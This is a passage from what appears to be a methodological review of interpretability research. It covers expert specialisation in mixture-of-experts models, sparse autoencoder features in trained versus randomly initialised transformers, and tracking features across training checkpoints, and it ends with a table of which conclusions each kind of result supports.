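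In one study, researchers trained 98 models on the same text with different methods of load balancing. Specialisation depended most on how many text sequences the training procedure balanced at once. Each sequence came from one language, so balancing within a single sequence worked against specialisation, as Lasy and colleagues' argument about load balancing predicts. Balancing over up to 64 sequences allowed the experts to specialise while all of them stayed in use. The same training data can therefore produce either specialised or unspecialised experts, so a lack of experts specialised in law doesn't show that a large model's training data had too little law.

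A combined score for how specialised and evenly used the experts were had a correlation of −0.80 with the loss, so models with higher scores tended to predict text better. When Falke and colleagues trained the same 98 set-ups on an ordinary data mix, the correlation between the original scores and the new loss was only −0.28. In deeper models, the first expert layer specialised little and the last specialised much more, so the conclusion could depend on which layer was measured.

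The testbed could also check the measures that researchers use on existing models. Suppose half of each language's tokens go to its own four experts and the other half are spread evenly over all 32. The Jaccard similarity of any two languages' top four experts is then 0, which correctly suggests complete separation. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.23 nats, a third of its maximum, because half of the tokens are distributed the same way in both languages. A researcher who found 0.23 between law and medicine might call the experts weakly specialised, even though a router that separates language-specific tokens perfectly can produce the same value.

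The testbed is an easy case because a single token is enough to identify a script. A measure that fails here can't be trusted on law and medicine, but one that succeeds might still miss a subject that is clear only from context.

### The same analysis on random weights

If a structure appears in both a trained model and an untrained one with the same architecture, it can arise without training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted SAEs to trained Pythia models and to copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. For the others, the researchers drew new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and either kept the trained token embeddings or replaced them too.

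To score each feature, a language model described it from examples and then judged, from the description, whether marked tokens in other passages really activated it. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Reconstruction measures were also often similar. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower.

This is partly because similar inputs produce similar activations even without training, as in the random image networks. The word "plaintiff" has the same embedding each time it occurs, so an SAE can find a "plaintiff" feature. Heap and colleagues confirmed part of this explanation with toy data, where random networks preserved sparse structure in their input and perhaps strengthened it. Since "plaintiff" is far more common in legal texts than in medical ones, an untrained model can appear to have a legal feature.

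Their other control was a trained model that received a new random vector for every occurrence of every token. Its scores fell to near chance, so the random models' results depended on each token having the same vector every time it occurred.

Heap and colleagues did find one difference between trained and random models, in the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens. A feature active only on "plaintiff" has an entropy of 0, while one equally active on "plaintiff", "defendant", "appellant" and "respondent" has an entropy of $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats. Entropy rose with depth in trained models, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. High entropy alone does not show that a feature represents an abstract concept, because the control with noisy inputs also had high entropy. But a legal feature is good evidence of learned structure if it is active on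 many words, has an accurate description and disappears when the weights are random.

Keeping the trained embeddings while randomizing the layers above them makes the test stricter. Those embeddings may already place "plaintiff" near "defendant", and random layers could preserve that similarity. A feature that appears in the randomized model only when the trained embeddings are kept is still learned, but the trained layers may have added little to it.

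Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, leave the model unchanged and randomise parts of the SAE. Their restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This still leaves room for learning, because such a direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with something useful that the SAE has learned. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, the most frequent ones. If real SAEs behave similarly, they could miss a concept that is common only in law, much as the Pile SAE largely missed refusal. A feature's absence from an SAE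 therefore doesn't prove that training failed to produce it in the model.

### Following a structure through training

Some developers publish *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during training. Researchers can use these to see when a structure appears, but following an SAE feature from one checkpoint to the next is difficult because separately fitted SAEs share few features. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) avoids this problem by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints. Each feature keeps the same number throughout but has a separate vector at each checkpoint, and changes in the vector's length show whether the feature is growing or fading.

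*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies a similar tool, a crosscoder, to Pythia models after 1 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Many early features detected single tokens, while later ones detected groups of tokens, such as nouns formed from verbs. Grammar detectors also grew stronger as many simple features faded. This fits the results from models with random weights, which had token detectors but not broader features.

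Zhao and colleagues examined their models after every pass through the data and found that the experimental and book models diverged most in the upper layers. The ranking of the layers by divergence stayed almost the same throughout training. Because the two models saw different data, their divergence gives some evidence about the effect of the other four categories. A single model's checkpoints cannot provide this evidence if every stage of training mixes all the domains. They can show when a legal feature appeared, but not whether legal text produced it, because the model was also training on French novels and Python code at the time. To test this, a researcher could continue training two copies of a checkpoint from before the feature appeared, one with legal text and one without it.

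### From results to conclusions

The conclusions below assume that the researcher refitted any SAE or probe for each model and that the difference is larger than the variation between random starts. The three Super Experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B are the same before and after post-training. The first row would apply to them if they were also absent from an untrained copy.

| Result | Permitted conclusion | Still open |
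|---|---|---|
| Present in the base and adapted models, absent from an untrained one | Training produced it, and the adaptation did not | Which part of the original training data mattered |
| Absent from the base model, present in the medical version | The adaptation produced it | Whether medical content was needed, or any further training would do |
| Present in the medical version but not in one adapted equally on other text | The medical content was needed in this set-up | Which feature of the medical texts mattered |
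| Equally strong in trained and untrained models | The test texts and the architecture are enough to produce it | Whether the trained model uses it |
| Present after training on all domains, absent when other text replaces the law | Legal text was needed in this set-up | Whether much larger models need it too |
| Still present without legal text | Legal text was not necessary | Whether legal text would strengthen it |
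| Appears between two checkpoints | The model learned it in that interval | Which data produced it, unless the copies trained on different data |
| Not found, by a method that also fails on the testbed | None | Whether the structure exists |
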